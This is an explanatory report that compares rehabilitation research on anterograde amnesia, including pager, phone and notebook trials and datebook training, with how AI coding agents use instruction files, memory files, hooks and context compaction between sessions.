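# What amnesia rehabilitation suggests about the notes and rule files that AI agents rely on

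## What amnesia removes, what an agent lacks between sessions, and how far the two compare

Anterograde amnesia is the inability to form lasting new memories of facts and events after a brain injury or illness. People with severe anterograde amnesia can often hold a conversation, use what they learned long ago and pick up a new manual skill, but they may not remember what they did an hour earlier or what they meant to do that afternoon. Since the 1980s clinicians have tested notebooks, pagers and later phones that do some of the remembering for them. These tools are external aids, a term for anything outside the head that stores information or prompts an action.

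AI agents have a problem that looks similar. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. The model starts each session with no memory of the last one, so people write rules and project facts into text files that load at the start, and some agents also keep their own notes. Whoever maintains these files has to decide which aid to choose, how to get the agent to consult it, how to word an entry, and what to do when an entry goes out of date. Memory clinics have faced the same questions with patients for decades. No published study appears to have tested whether the clinics' answers carry over to agents, so every lesson drawn from patients is an inference that needs checking against data from agents.

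### What amnesia takes and what it leaves

*Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia* (Allen, 2018) lists head injury, epilepsy surgery, lack of oxygen, viral infection of the brain and alcohol-related Korsakoff's syndrome among the causes of amnesia. The damage most often involves the hippocampus, a structure on the inner side of each temporal lobe.

The best-known amnesia patient is H.M. In 1953 the neurosurgeon William Scoville removed tissue from both his medial temporal lobes, including the hippocampus, to stop severe seizures. Thompson (2005), in *Memory*, gives his IQ as 110 and his score on a standard set of memory tests as 64. H.M. could hold a short string of digits in mind as well as most people, but he could not remember the names of people he met repeatedly. He also did not know the meaning of words that entered everyday English after his operation, such as "jacuzzi"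 and "frisbee".

The loss falls hardest on events. Patients may keep almost nothing after more than about 30 seconds of distraction, Allen reports. New facts mostly go too, though researchers dispute how completely, since people whose damage dates from birth or infancy have learned a good deal of general knowledge, if slowly. Much else usually survives:

- old factual knowledge and language;
- working memory, the short-term holding of a small amount of information, as long as nothing interrupts;
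- procedural memory, which is memory for how to do things and which repetition can still train.

*Memory as Social Glue* describes K.C., a patient who lost nearly all of his hippocampus on both sides in a motorcycle accident. He kept his language, general intelligence and most of the facts he had learned before the crash.

Patients don't fit these lists neatly. Thompson considers the common phrase "complete inability" to remember an exaggeration, because H.M. did reasonably well in memory experiments when he had plenty of study time. Patients also differ in the location and extent of their damage and in how they have adapted to it, and Allen warns that this makes findings hard to generalise beyond single studies. Much of the rehabilitation research covers stroke and head injury in general, where memory loss is often milder than H.M.'s and comes with other problems.

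### Remembering to do something later

Daily routines depend most on prospective memory, which is remembering to carry out an intention later. The intention can be time-based, such as taking a pill at eight, or event-based, such as passing on a message at the next meeting with a colleague. About half of the cognitive failures that people record in daily life involve such intentions, according to *Why do we forget?* (Haas, Hering and colleagues, 2026).

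Prospective memory is difficult partly because nobody prompts the person to remember. Someone busy with something else has to notice the cue, recall without help what it was for, and stop to act on it, which is why *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models* describes the task as a heavy burden on self-initiated processing. Psychologists therefore divide prospective memory into a prospective component, which is remembering that there is something to do and when, and a retrospective component, which is remembering what it is.

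Remembering what to do and remembering to do it on time can fail separately. *Prospective Memory Impairment and Executive Dysfunction in Prefrontal Lobe Damaged Patients* reports on two people, G.P. and V.B., with injuries at the front of the brain. Examiners asked them to carry out actions after a set time. Without prompting, G.P. started none, and V.B. remembered once that something was due, against an average of 3.62 for healthy controls. After a reminder from an examiner, G.P. carried out 15 actions correctly, against 15.3 for controls. V.B. recalled 13.5, some of them without help, against 14.4 for controls. Both patients named this failure to act on delayed intentions as their most disabling problem. They knew what to do, so they did not have H.M.'s kind of amnesia. A densely amnesic person is likely to need both something that stores what they have to do and something that reminds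 them in time.

After a traumatic brain injury, people with poor prospective memory may need a carer at home, miss social engagements and be seen as unreliable at work, according to *The efficacy of prospective memory rehabilitation plus metacognitive skills training*. *Validation of the Prospective Memory Concerns Questionnaire (PMCQ)* cites research in which the use of memory aids predicted independence after brain injury, although this could also be because more capable patients are more likely to use aids.

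However, people often fail to carry out their plans for reasons other than forgetting. Haas and colleagues asked 102 distance-learning students to record their plans for the next day and to give a reason whenever one fell through. The students recorded 1,823 plans. Across this data and a second dataset, forgetting explained only about 10–14% of the failures. The other reasons participants could choose included changed priorities, lack of time, tiredness and outside causes. These were healthy adults, and forgetting surely explains a larger share of failures among amnesic patients. Still, forgetting is also only one possible explanation when an agent breaks a rule.

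### What a coding agent has at the start of a session, and what is gone at the end

Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) represents the model as a function, f(x) → ŷ, where x is the input, ŷ is the output, and f is the relation learned in training. Ordinary use does not change f, so anything newer than the training data, such as a new library version or a decision from yesterday, has to be supplied in x.

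For a language model, x is the text in the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. The harness assembles that text. This is the software around the model that supplies its context, runs its tools and can enforce checks. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, trace how developers have moved their effort outward over the past few years, from the weights to the context and from there to the harness. Three parts of the harness matter most here:

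- An instruction file is a text file of rules and project facts that loads at the start of a session. CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md are common names for it.
- A memory file holds notes that an agent writes itself and reads in later sessions.
- A hook is code that runs automatically at a set event, for example before a commit (the step that records a change in a project's history).

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example because the company documents what goes into the agent's context window. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes a session to fix a login bug and gives representative sizes in tokens, the words or pieces of words that models process.

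1. Before the user types anything, the harness loads about 7,850 tokens. The largest item is the system prompt, Anthropic's own standing instructions, at 4,200. The project's instruction file takes 1,800, the user's personal one 320 and the agent's memory file 680. The rest covers the operating system and folder, the names of available tools, and one-line descriptions of skills, which are longer guides that the model can load when it needs them.
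2. The user types a request of 45 tokens.
3. The model opens four source files, which add 6,900 tokens. Two short rules, one on the project's interfaces and one on testing, load at this point because someone had tied them to those kinds of file.
4. The model explains the bug, corrects the code, adds a test and runs the test suite. After each edit a hook tidies the formatting. The window now holds about 19,700 tokens.
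5. If the session goes on long enough, the harness compacts it, replacing the conversation with a summary. The summary keeps the user's requests, errors and their fixes, important code snippets and unfinished tasks. Full tool outputs and the model's intermediate reasoning drop out.
6. The session ends, and the next one starts with an empty window and step 1.

After step 6, the agent loses everything specific to the session, which *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes as observations, tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. The corrected code, the new test, the instruction file and any notes the model wrote remain on disk. In the example, the model had worked out that the software cancelled a login credential too early. That explanation reaches the next session only if it is in a code comment, a commit message or a note.

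A larger context window delays the loss but doesn't prevent it. The example assumes a window of 200,000 tokens, and many current Claude models accept a million, but Anthropic states that compaction works the same way at the larger size. Compaction also affects some rules more than others. The harness rereads the project's main instruction file from disk, but rules tied to particular files are summarized with the conversation and reload only when the model next opens a matching file.

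According to Anthropic's current documentation, only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main memory file load, whichever comes first. The instruction file loads in full up to a very large size. It arrives as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that the model will follow it strictly. For anything that must happen at a fixed point, the company recommends a hook, which runs regardless of what the model does.

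Without files like these, users have to remember the context themselves and repeat it to the agent. A developer writing on a Microsoft (2026) blog timed this work and spent 68 minutes a day re-explaining a project after compactions and new sessions. The figure is anecdotal, since it covers one person over one week, though many users will recognise the chore.

### How far the comparison goes

People who build agents have compared them to people with amnesia for some time. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy likened language models to a coworker with anterograde amnesia, in remarks collected in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025). He also compared them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who lives by notes and tattoos, except that nobody had yet given the models a scratchpad. apattichis bases a whole post, *The Memento Problem*, on the same film. The film is a reasonable choice, since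 Thompson calls its picture of severe anterograde amnesia generally accurate.

The comparison is rarer in academic work. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) compares language models with Korsakoff patients, since both can talk fluently and appear continuous without lasting memory. The paper calls the clinical profile "diagnostically practical rather than merely metaphorical". But it is a conceptual paper that describes how the failures look, and it does not test whether anything that helps a Korsakoff patient also helps a model.

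Shared vocabulary can make the two fields seem closer than they are. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent memory into sensory, working, episodic, semantic and procedural kinds, all terms from human psychology. In an agent, "procedural memory" often means a stored skill or workflow, which may be a page of text that anyone can open and edit. In a patient, it means a skill that shows in performance even when the person cannot recall learning it. From here on, this report uses the term in its clinical sense.

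The table sets out where the two cases resemble each other and where they part.

| | Person with anterograde amnesia | Agent | Bearing on clinical lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old knowledge | Keeps most of it | Keeps it in the weights | Likeness: an aid can assume general knowledge |
| Short-term holding | Small amounts, until a distraction | Very large amounts, until compaction or the end of the session | Partial likeness: weakens lessons about losing the thread within minutes |
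| New facts and events | Loses most of them | Loses all of them unless a file holds them | Likeness: supports writing things down |
| Consulting the aid | Has to remember the notebook and find the page | Receives the whole instruction file in seconds | Difference: weakens lessons about getting an aid opened |
| Practice | Can build a habit over weeks | Gains no habit from use | Difference: weakens lessons about training |
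| Repeated testing | One person, who changes with practice | Identical copies, thousands of runs | Difference: weakens the case for relying on small clinical studies |
| Response to instructions | Weighs them and may refuse | Has training that gives them authority | Difference: weakens lessons about persuasion |
| Feelings | Embarrassment, fatigue, frustration | No known counterpart that affects use of the file | Difference: weakens lessons about comfort and motivation |
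| Helpers | Family and professional carers | A maintainer, sometimes nobody during the run | Difference: weakens success rates that depended on carers |

Reading speed is probably the most obvious difference between an agent and a patient with amnesia, but it is easy to overrate. *Memory rehabilitation* (Gopi, Wilding and Madan, 2022) describes a familiar problem with external aids, which is that patients have to remember to use them. An agent avoids this problem with an instruction file that the harness loads at every start, but not with anything the harness does not load. Claude Code's memory file, for example, serves as an index to longer notes on single topics, and the model sees those notes only if it opens them. With such notes, an agent is in much the same position as a patient who has to remember to check a notebook.

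The comparison seems weakest for practice, because several clinical methods depend on memory that survives amnesia. In the method of vanishing cues, a therapist gives as much of a cue as the patient needs, then withdraws it bit by bit over many trials. This can work because the patient retains something from each trial. An agent retains nothing from practice, so if a maintainer removes a reminder because the agent "has learned it by now", the agent has to work without it. A company can retrain a model, but the person looking after an instruction file usually can't. Even without formal training, patients carry over traces of experience. In some studies that Thompson describes, they recalled a list of words poorly but read those words aloud faster than new ones, by as large a margin as healthy people did. So a clinical success may depend partly on remaining memory that no agent has.

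A maintainer can start a thousand sessions from identical files, change one sentence, and count how often the agent follows the rule. A clinic can't repeat a test this way, because it may have only one patient, and three months of training will have changed that patient. Where a clinical finding and a direct test on agents address the same question, the test should therefore take priority. Allen's warning about generalising between patients supports this. If results from one patient may not hold for another, nobody should expect them to hold unchanged for a language model. Clinical work is then most useful for suggesting what to test.

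The authority of notes is harder to compare. Developers train models to follow instructions and to rank them above text that comes back from tools, so much clinical advice on getting patients to accept memory aids is irrelevant to agents. This training may also remove a safeguard. A patient who finds "dentist, 3 pm" in his diary can ask his wife whether that was last week. An agent that treats its file as authoritative might just act on the out-of-date entry. Even then, it may not follow everything in the file. Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions, and that vague ones are harder to follow reliably.

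Patients' feelings affect the clinical results as well as the advice. Gopi and colleagues note that patients need some awareness of their memory problem before they have a reason to use an aid, and they list fatigue and frustration among the barriers to computer-based training. In a trial, a pager left at home out of embarrassment counts as a failure of the pager, and agents have no equivalent failure. Some poor clinical results may therefore underestimate how well similar aids would work for agents. Carers bias the comparison in the opposite direction, because a wife who fills in the calendar or a nurse who notices the untouched pill box is part of the reason the aid works, and an agent running overnight may have nobody in that role.

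### Why a list helps

In the early 1990s, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman offered an explanation of external aids that fits both cases, and Zhou and colleagues build their review on it. A shopping list changes the shopper's task from recalling the items to recognising them on the page, without enlarging the shopper's memory. A map similarly makes hidden relations between places visible. Norman called such objects cognitive artifacts. On this account, they are useful because they change a problem into one that the user's existing abilities can handle.

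In their review, Zhou and colleagues apply this to agents. A model with no stored notes would have to recover a project's history from its weights, which don't contain it. If it is given the right passage, it only has to recognise what is relevant and use it, which models do well. The review concludes that the quality of selection matters more than the amount stored, because retrieving the wrong notes from a huge archive leaves the task as hard as before. It adds that stored notes can be stale, too abstract to act on, so detailed that they bury the point, or in conflict with one another. This is an interpretation of how existing systems work, not a measured effect, but it suggests that maintainers would do better to ask whether the notes make the present decision easier than whether they have written everything down.

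In memory research, "recognition" means judging whether one has met an item before, and psychologists disagree about how well amnesic patients do this. Allen cites a study of 29 patients with hippocampal damage whose recall was worse than their recognition, and another group that found widespread recognition problems too. Norman's list works either way, because a patient can act on "buy milk" with no memory of having written it, as long as the entry makes sense to a stranger. An agent also reads every note as a stranger would, so "use the approach we agreed on" is useless to both.

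Norman's account has less to offer on timing. A shopping list works in the shop because the shopper is already holding it and already shopping. A rule such as "run the tests before committing" is in the agent's context from the start, so the agent doesn't have to recall it, but the commit may come a hundred steps later with no reminder of the rule. In clinical terms this is an event-based intention, close to what G.P. could carry out after a reminder but did not start alone. Nobody has shown that models miss such rules for reasons that resemble G.P.'s. The difference between having an instruction and remembering to act on it is still useful for choosing an aid, because a notebook stores the instruction but doesn't prompt anyone at the right moment.

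## Choosing an aid: what trials found about notebooks, pagers and phones

When choosing an external aid, it helps to distinguish stores, such as notebooks, from reminders, such as pagers. A pager set for half past two on Tuesday sounds even if the patient has forgotten his three o'clock dentist's appointment.

Drawing on the experience of an occupational therapist who has a memory disorder, Masaki, Yokoi and colleagues (2024) argue that an aid needs both to store information and to cue the person to return to it. They rate smartphones as far more useful than paper pocketbooks, which most people in rehabilitation use but which provide no such cue.

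A memory aid that stores information but gives no reminder, such as a diary, depends on the ability the patient has lost, because opening it at the right time is itself a prospective memory task. Instead of remembering to go to the dentist, the patient has to remember to check the diary, which is easier mainly because it is the same every day and can become a habit. Until it does, the patient may miss appointments that are correctly written in the diary.

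Common aids differ in how much they leave to the patient:

| Aid | Holds the details | Gives a signal by itself | What the patient still has to remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook or diary | Yes | No | To write in it and to open it |
| Wall calendar or whiteboard | Yes | No, though it may catch the eye | To update it and to look |
| Plain alarm | No | Yes | What the alarm is for |
| Phone calendar | Yes | Yes, once someone has set it | To enter the appointment, and to keep the phone charged and nearby |
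| Paging service run by staff | Yes | Yes | To carry the pager |

A phone calendar can remind a patient of an appointment only if someone has typed it in. *Investigating assistive technology to support memory for people with cognitive impairments* (Jamieson, 2016), a doctoral thesis from the University of Glasgow, describes a test of an app called ForgetMeNot with three people who had severe brain injuries and lived in a rehabilitation hospital. The app interrupted them six times a day to encourage them to set reminders. They set more reminders and completed more of their daily memory tasks than when they had the same app without the interruptions. Three people are too few to settle much, but the study identifies setting reminders as a step that patients have to do themselves with a phone but not with a paging service.

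### The NeuroPage trials

The reminder with the longest research record is NeuroPage, a paging service. An engineer in California whose son had a head injury developed it with a neuropsychologist. The patient and family agree on a list of messages and times with the staff. A computer sends each message at its set time to the patient's pager, which beeps or vibrates and shows the text. Since staff do the programming, the patient needs very little training.

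Wilson, Evans and colleagues (1997), in *Evaluation of NeuroPage*, tested the pager with 15 people. Some had an organic memory impairment, while others had trouble with planning and organisation after frontal lobe damage. The study used an ABA design, with a baseline phase without the pager, a phase with it, and another phase without it, so each person served as their own control. The participants had different targets, some much easier to remember than others, so the researchers used a statistical test that allows for a different starting success rate on each target and then calculates an average improvement. All 15 did significantly better with the pager than at baseline.

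The pager helped all 15 participants, which is rare in rehabilitation. It can therefore work for people with quite different problems, but a sample of 15 is too small to estimate how often it would work across a whole clinic.

*George* (Wilson, Emslie and colleagues, 1999) describes one participant in the later evaluation, a young man with very severe memory impairments from a road accident several years earlier. The researchers gave him the pager, took it away and gave it back (an ABAB design). The second introduction matters because natural recovery might explain one improvement, but it would be unlikely to stop and start with the pager. George responded well and was able to live independently with the device.

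In 2001 the same researchers published a much larger test, a randomised crossover trial with 143 people aged 8 to 83. All of them had problems with memory, planning, attention or organisation, often with more than one. According to Jamieson, the causes were traumatic brain injury (63 people), stroke (36), brain damage from lack of oxygen, meningitis or encephalitis (21), degenerative disease (10) and other conditions (13).

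The trial lasted 16 weeks. After a two-week baseline, one group had the pager for seven weeks and then returned it. The other group waited those seven weeks and then had the pager for seven. This design allowed a comparison between people with and without a pager over the same period, while still giving everyone the treatment.

More than 80% of those who completed the trial were significantly more successful with the pager than at baseline in everyday activities such as self-care, taking medicines and keeping appointments. That figure excludes anyone who gave up on the pager and left the trial, so the share of all patients who would benefit is probably lower.

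Participants also knew whether they had a pager. In Jamieson's review, two raters scored the trial 4 out of 10 on a standard checklist for randomised studies. Studies of memory technology lost marks on this checklist mainly because they were not blinded, so participants and researchers knew who was receiving the treatment. Hope could therefore have influenced what people reported. It seems unlikely that hope alone would produce a gain this common, but it could easily have made the gain look larger.

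### What happened after the pager went back

Most of the people who improved in the 2001 trial were still doing better seven weeks after returning the pager. If the pager had only stood in for a missing ability, their performance should have fallen after they returned it.

Fish, Manly and colleagues (2008), in *Compensatory strategies for acquired disorders of memory and planning*, reanalysed the data to see who had kept the gains. They compared the 36 stroke patients with participants who had traumatic brain injury. The pager helped both groups while they had it. Afterwards, the head-injury group as a whole kept its improvement, but the stroke group returned to baseline.

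The stroke patients were older than the head-injury patients, their injuries were more recent, and they had poorer executive function, which covers planning, starting a task, switching between tasks and checking one's own performance. Within the head-injury group, people with poorer executive function were less likely to keep their gains, even after Fish and colleagues allowed for the demographic differences. They suggest that executive problems may determine whether a few weeks with a pager are enough to establish a routine that then continues on its own.

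The suggestion is plausible. After seven weeks of pager reminders to take tablets at breakfast, a patient could form a habit, with breakfast itself as the cue. A person who has trouble starting tasks might never form that link, however often the pager sounds. But the evidence is only a correlation, and Jamieson warns that many of the people in the re-analysis were chosen because they had responded well to the pager. This warning probably applies to the head-injury group, since the stroke group is as large as the trial's entire stroke sample. If so, the contrast between the groups may be exaggerated.

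In his review, Jamieson also pooled results for 36 people from 17 single-case studies. He used a measure called non-overlap of all pairs, which compares each score without the device to each score with it and gives the share of pairs in which the score with the device is better. Chance alone would give about 0.5.

For devices that remind people of an intention, Jamieson's comparison of the first baseline with the first treatment phase gave 0.81. Comparing the treatment phase with the phase after the device was removed gave only 0.58, because people still did almost as well as they had with it. For devices that talk a person through the steps of one task, such as washing hands, the same comparisons gave 0.96 and 0.93, so people lost nearly all the benefit on removal.

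Habit is one explanation for the lasting gains. Another is that some of these people were recovering anyway. The two explanations are hard to separate because many of the studies never removed the device. Jamieson also tested smartwatch reminders with four people after brain injury, and all four got markedly worse at their memory tasks when they gave the watch back. A clinician probably can't tell from the diagnosis whether a patient still needs the pager. The safer course is to take it away for a trial period and keep counting missed tasks, as in the final phase of an ABA design.

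### A trial with ordinary texts as the control

A patient who receives a pager gets a signal at the right time, a message with the right content, the interest of the researchers and the expectation of doing better. Comparing a pager with no pager cannot separate the effects of these four things.

Goodwin, Lincoln and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of NeuroPage as a memory aid for people with Multiple Sclerosis*, used a stricter comparison. They recruited 38 people with multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system in which roughly half of patients report memory problems. Each person received NeuroPage reminders for two months, and all but one chose to have them as texts on a mobile phone. For another two months they received texts of news headlines or sport instead, on the same schedule unless they asked for a different one. The order was random, with 17 people getting the reminders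 first and 21 getting the news or sport texts first.

The main outcome was the score on the Everyday Memory Questionnaire. Respondents rate how often they experience 28 everyday difficulties, many of them memory failures, for a total between 0 and 112. The average was almost the same after the reminders (40.3) as after the ordinary texts (40.7). Ratings by relatives and other informants did not differ significantly either.

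The daily diaries gave a different result. In the last two weeks of each phase, participants recorded how often they forgot the tasks they had wanted reminders for. They forgot about 9% of those tasks with the reminders and about 30% with the news texts. They also reported less distress during the reminder phase, although Goodwin and colleagues accept that the news texts may have raised distress rather than the reminders lowering it.

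The questionnaire and diary results are compatible. The questionnaire covers lapses such as failing to recognise a face, which no timed message can prevent, and a reminder to take a tablet should improve tablet-taking and little else. Still, the questionnaire was the researchers' main measure, and it showed no improvement. Only 20 people supplied diary data for each phase. The researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so one or two could have been significant by chance. The participants also knew which texts they were getting and kept the diaries themselves. The diary result is encouraging, but it needs to be confirmed in a larger trial.

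The earlier NeuroPage studies compared the pager with usual care rather than with ordinary texts, and they measured success on tasks that each patient had chosen. They therefore showed gains on those tasks, and the multiple sclerosis trial gives no reason to think that memory in general improved as well.

The trial also makes it less likely that the earlier gains came only from regular buzzing and the attention of a research team. The news texts buzzed at the same hours, but people forgot about three times as many tasks, so the content of the message seems to matter. However, many participants said that the benefit lasted into the phase with ordinary texts. For them, the sound of an incoming message may have been enough to bring the task back to mind. Others lost the benefit as soon as the reminders stopped. Goodwin and colleagues conclude that whether the content or the signal matters more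 may depend on the kind of memory impairment. A person who retains nothing of the plan would presumably need the content every time.

Medication was the most common subject of the reminders people asked for, at 36% in one group and 47% in the other. Another 6–8% told the recipient to check a calendar or diary. These participants were using reminders to prompt themselves to consult stored information, the combination that Masaki and colleagues recommend. In one group, 6% of the reminders were about charging the phone.

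Reminders can also fail to reach people. Ten participants did not get their messages as planned at the start, so the team had to restart the trial. Even after the restart, the researchers could not check whether people had read the messages or left the phone on silent.

### Electronic aids in general, and whether they beat paper

NeuroPage is one product, and phones have since replaced it. Jamieson reviewed 43 studies of memory technology for people with brain injury or degenerative disease, 30 of which tested devices that remind people to do things they had planned. Seven group studies reported enough data to combine, covering 147 people who all had an acquired brain injury (damage that occurs after birth, such as from an accident or a stroke).

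The combined effect was d = 1.27, meaning that the average with a device was 1.27 standard deviations better than the average without one. Researchers conventionally call a d above 0.8 large. On this estimate, the average person with a device would do better than roughly nine in ten people without one.

That figure is probably too high. The results of the seven studies range from 0.21 to 3.02 and are skewed towards large positive effects, which suggests that some studies with disappointing results were never published. Jamieson calculates that 15 unpublished studies with no effect would bring the average below 0.4, a threshold for practical significance. So there is probably some benefit, but its size is uncertain. The average excludes the 2001 NeuroPage trial, which had almost as many participants as the seven studies together, because its report lacked the necessary figures.

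The meta-analysis also says little about the choice most clinics face, which is between a phone and a diary. Five of the seven studies compared a device with whatever the participants normally did. Only two used paper as the comparison, and they disagree:

- In a study of 34 people, the comparison group had 16 hours of training with a paper diary. The electronic organiser came out only slightly ahead (d = 0.21).
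- In a study of 12 people, the comparison was a paper diary with 90 minutes of training. Google Calendar came out far ahead (d = 2.84).

Paper may do nearly as well when someone thoroughly teaches people how to use it. This is a guess, because it rests on two small studies that differ in many other respects. Jamieson asks for trials that provide the same amount of training with both aids, which seems the right request.

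Clinical guidelines are firmer than this. In its updated recommendations, *INCOG 2.0 Guidelines for Cognitive Rehabilitation Following Traumatic Brain Injury, Part V* (Velikonja, Ponsford and colleagues, 2023), an international panel makes external aids the primary strategy for severe memory impairment. The panel prefers electronic reminder devices such as smartphones to other external aids, and for complex tasks it recommends devices that cue each step.

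KITE's *J. Cognitive Functions*, a page of clinical guidance from a rehabilitation research institute in Toronto, turns the panel's work into instructions for practitioners. It gives external aids its highest grade of evidence and names notebooks and whiteboards alongside phones. Patients and their carers must both have training in using the aid. The choice should take account of:

- the patient's age and the severity of the impairment;
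- earlier use of electronic and other memory devices;
- cognitive strengths and weaknesses, including executive skills;
- other physical conditions;
- cost, portability and reliability.

Internal strategies, such as forming a mental image of what one has to remember, tend to work best for people with mild to moderate impairment or with some executive skills intact. For people with severe impairment, KITE advises using them only alongside external aids, and only where they prove effective. This is because a patient has to remember to form the image and later to call it up.

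KITE also states that several randomised trials found pagers and mobile devices more effective than notebooks or calendars. This overstates the evidence, because two of the four studies it cites, the 2001 NeuroPage trial and the re-analysis by Fish and colleagues, did not compare the pager with a notebook. It is still reasonable to prefer electronic reminders, since a reminder removes a step at which patients fail, but the preference rests more on that reasoning than on direct comparisons.

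### Who does not use an aid, and why

In a trial, a researcher hands over the device, explains it and checks that it works. Outside trials, many people with memory problems never start using an aid or soon stop.

Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2003), in *Who makes good use of memory aids?*, interviewed 101 people with memory problems after brain injury, and their carers. Calendars, wall charts and notebooks were the most common aids, and few people used electronic organisers. The best predictors of using more aids were younger age, more time since the injury, greater use of aids before it, and a better score on a measure of attention.

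The importance of earlier use suggests that aids work best when they extend old habits. Someone who kept a diary for twenty years before an accident may still have the routine of writing in it, even if they can't remember last week. Time since injury probably matters because people need to run into their difficulties repeatedly before they organise their lives around them.

Evans and colleagues found no link between the rehabilitation people had received and their use of aids. They concluded that rehabilitation was either failing to teach people to use aids or not encouraging them to.

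Jamieson, Cullen and colleagues (2015), in *Technological memory aid use by people with acquired brain injury*, repeated the survey by post in Scotland in 2013 and 2014 and received 81 complete replies. The share of respondents using phone reminders had risen from about 3% to 38%, and the share using alarms and timers from 9% to 38%. Low-tech methods were still far more common. 86% left things in noticeable places, and nearly four in five used calendars, lists or another person to remind them. Almost a quarter used no technological aid.

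The factors that predicted technology use had changed little. People used more technology after their injury if they were younger, had used technology before it, or currently used many paper aids and other strategies. People seem to have added phones to the older methods without giving those methods up.

The rise in phone use may have been smaller than it looks. The team sent out 308 questionnaires, and people who can fill in a long form and post it back are probably better organised than the average patient. The earlier sample also seems to have included people with more severe injuries. Phone use very likely still rose, since phones had become ordinary in the meantime.

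In the Scottish survey, people who rated their memory as worse used more aids. Earlier surveys had measured memory with tests and found that people with better memory tended to use more aids. Jamieson and colleagues suggest that awareness of the problem may explain both findings. Someone with fairly good memory can remember having forgotten things, so he rates his memory as poor and starts using a diary. Someone with very poor memory may forget the failures too and rate his memory as good.

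This remains a conjecture, because the Scottish survey did not test anyone's memory. A third of the respondents rated their memory within the normal range, although all had memory difficulties by their own account, someone else's or their clinic's. Some may have had only mild problems, and others may not have known how bad theirs were.

KITE recommends self-monitoring with feedback for people with impaired self-awareness, and suggests training such as showing patients a video of their own performance. Having someone else program the reminders partly compensates for impaired self-awareness, because the patient doesn't have to see the need for each message, though he still has to agree to carry the device.

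People who know about their memory problem may refuse an aid for other reasons. Jamieson reviews interviews in which people with brain injury feared looking stupid if others saw them using a memory aid. Some believed memory is like a muscle and an aid would weaken it. Others felt that technology was not for them. The man in *Google Calendar*, a single-case study, rejected other memory strategies as potentially stigmatising but accepted a calendar on his phone, which looks like everybody else's.

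Baldwin (2012), in *Factors influencing the uptake of memory compensations following acquired brain injury*, notes that therapy can't change a patient's age or the date of the accident. She therefore studied beliefs about health and perceptions of aids, which a therapist might be able to influence. She concludes that, above all, an aid should fit the person's way of life. On her account, someone who seems an unlikely user based on the surveys may still do well with the right aid.

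Even a patient who accepts an aid may never start using it. In *AppReminders*, Jamieson, McClelland and colleagues (2023) randomised 29 people with brain injury between two reminder apps, but only 21 attended a session to learn how to use one. All 29 had already completed three weeks of baseline recording, so they were unlikely to be the least motivated patients.

Two small studies in Jamieson's thesis show that a reminder can arrive on time and still not help. In one, a participant heard or felt the alarms but decided not to do the task, which the researchers put down to motivation. In the other, three of five people got no benefit from phone reminders. They differed from the two who did benefit in their level of cognitive impairment and in how independently they lived.

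### How far the results apply to dense amnesia

Few of the people in these trials had severe amnesia and otherwise intact thinking, as H.M. did, and the trials do not report separate results for those who might have. The 1997 study deliberately included patients whose main problem was planning, and the 2001 trial accepted anyone with memory, planning, attention or organisation problems. In the multiple sclerosis trial, memory problems were generally milder than H.M.'s, with average scores in the low to below-average range.

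The mix of participants could bias the estimated benefit for densely amnesic people in either direction. A person who mainly has trouble getting started may need only a nudge, and someone with moderate memory loss may recall the details once the pager sounds. A densely amnesic person has to get everything from the message, so may benefit less than these trials suggest. On the other hand, many participants had executive problems that make it harder to act on a message, so an amnesic patient without those problems might respond better than the average participant did.

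The direct evidence comes from small studies. The pager let George live on his own despite a very severe memory impairment. Jamieson's review also lists a NeuroPage study of five people who had had encephalitis, a brain infection well known to cause amnesia, but the study's report gave too little data for him to analyse. Svoboda, Rowe and Murphy, who work with memory patients in Toronto, state that smartphones can support prospective memory even in people with amnesia, provided they receive suitable training. The training uses memory systems that the amnesia has spared.

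For a patient with severe amnesia, the best-supported choice is a timed reminder that someone else programs and that states the whole task. People with acquired brain injury carry out more of their planned tasks while they receive such reminders. Whether they can manage once the reminders stop varies from person to person, and poor executive function is a warning sign that they may not. A notebook can still hold what doesn't fit into a short message, as long as something prompts the patient to open it.

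## Training a patient to use a notebook, and what replaces the training for an agent

Therapists can pair a notebook with a watch that chimes every hour, since the notebook itself gives no reminder to open it. The patient has to learn that the chime means "open the notebook", but someone with severe amnesia won't remember the explanation, so therapists teach the response through repetition. Procedural memory often survives amnesia, so checking the notebook can become a habit even if the patient never recalls learning it.

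An agent, which forms no habits from use, can do without some of this training, but the rest needs a substitute.

### A datebook and an hourly chime

In *Comprehensive Program of External Cuing to Enhance Procedural Memory*, Kime, Lamb and Wilson describe such training in detail. Their patient was a 24-year-old woman who developed amnesia after status epilepticus, a prolonged seizure, which she had in hospital some months after a road accident. She joined a day programme in Phoenix, Arizona, 20 months after the accident, and two weeks later she still could not find the toilet there. Her delayed recall of short stories and simple designs was at the first percentile, and she needed supervision to take her medicines.

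The team gave her a datebook and a watch with an hourly alarm. Each day had a page with a space for appointments, an "action record" for reminders and notes, and a summary. Other sections held instructions for the watch, the therapists' names and meeting places, the purpose of each session, and maps of the unit and of her apartment complex.

At first she resisted the chime, and carrying the datebook in public embarrassed her. The staff kept prompting her anyway. They also gave her messages to carry between therapists, so she practised writing things down and looking them up. Her family learned to cue her at home.

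The staff wrote out a procedure for almost every task with several steps. They then had her try it, because only a trial could show whether the steps were detailed enough for her to finish alone.

In the first 21 days she checked the datebook on 47.6% of the chimes, with a lot of help from staff and family. After 64 days in the programme she checked it on every chime for seven days in a row without help. She was still at that level at three follow-ups, which Kime and colleagues place at about 4, 7 and 13 months after discharge, although by their day counts each would be roughly two months later.

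Her scores on standard memory tests hardly changed, but her score on a test of prospective memory that allows note-taking rose from 40% to 80% after 40 days and to 90% at discharge. She took no notes the first time. By the last session she took them without a prompt and checked them often, although she did not remember having done the test before. This is good evidence that she had learned a procedure even though her memory for events had not improved.

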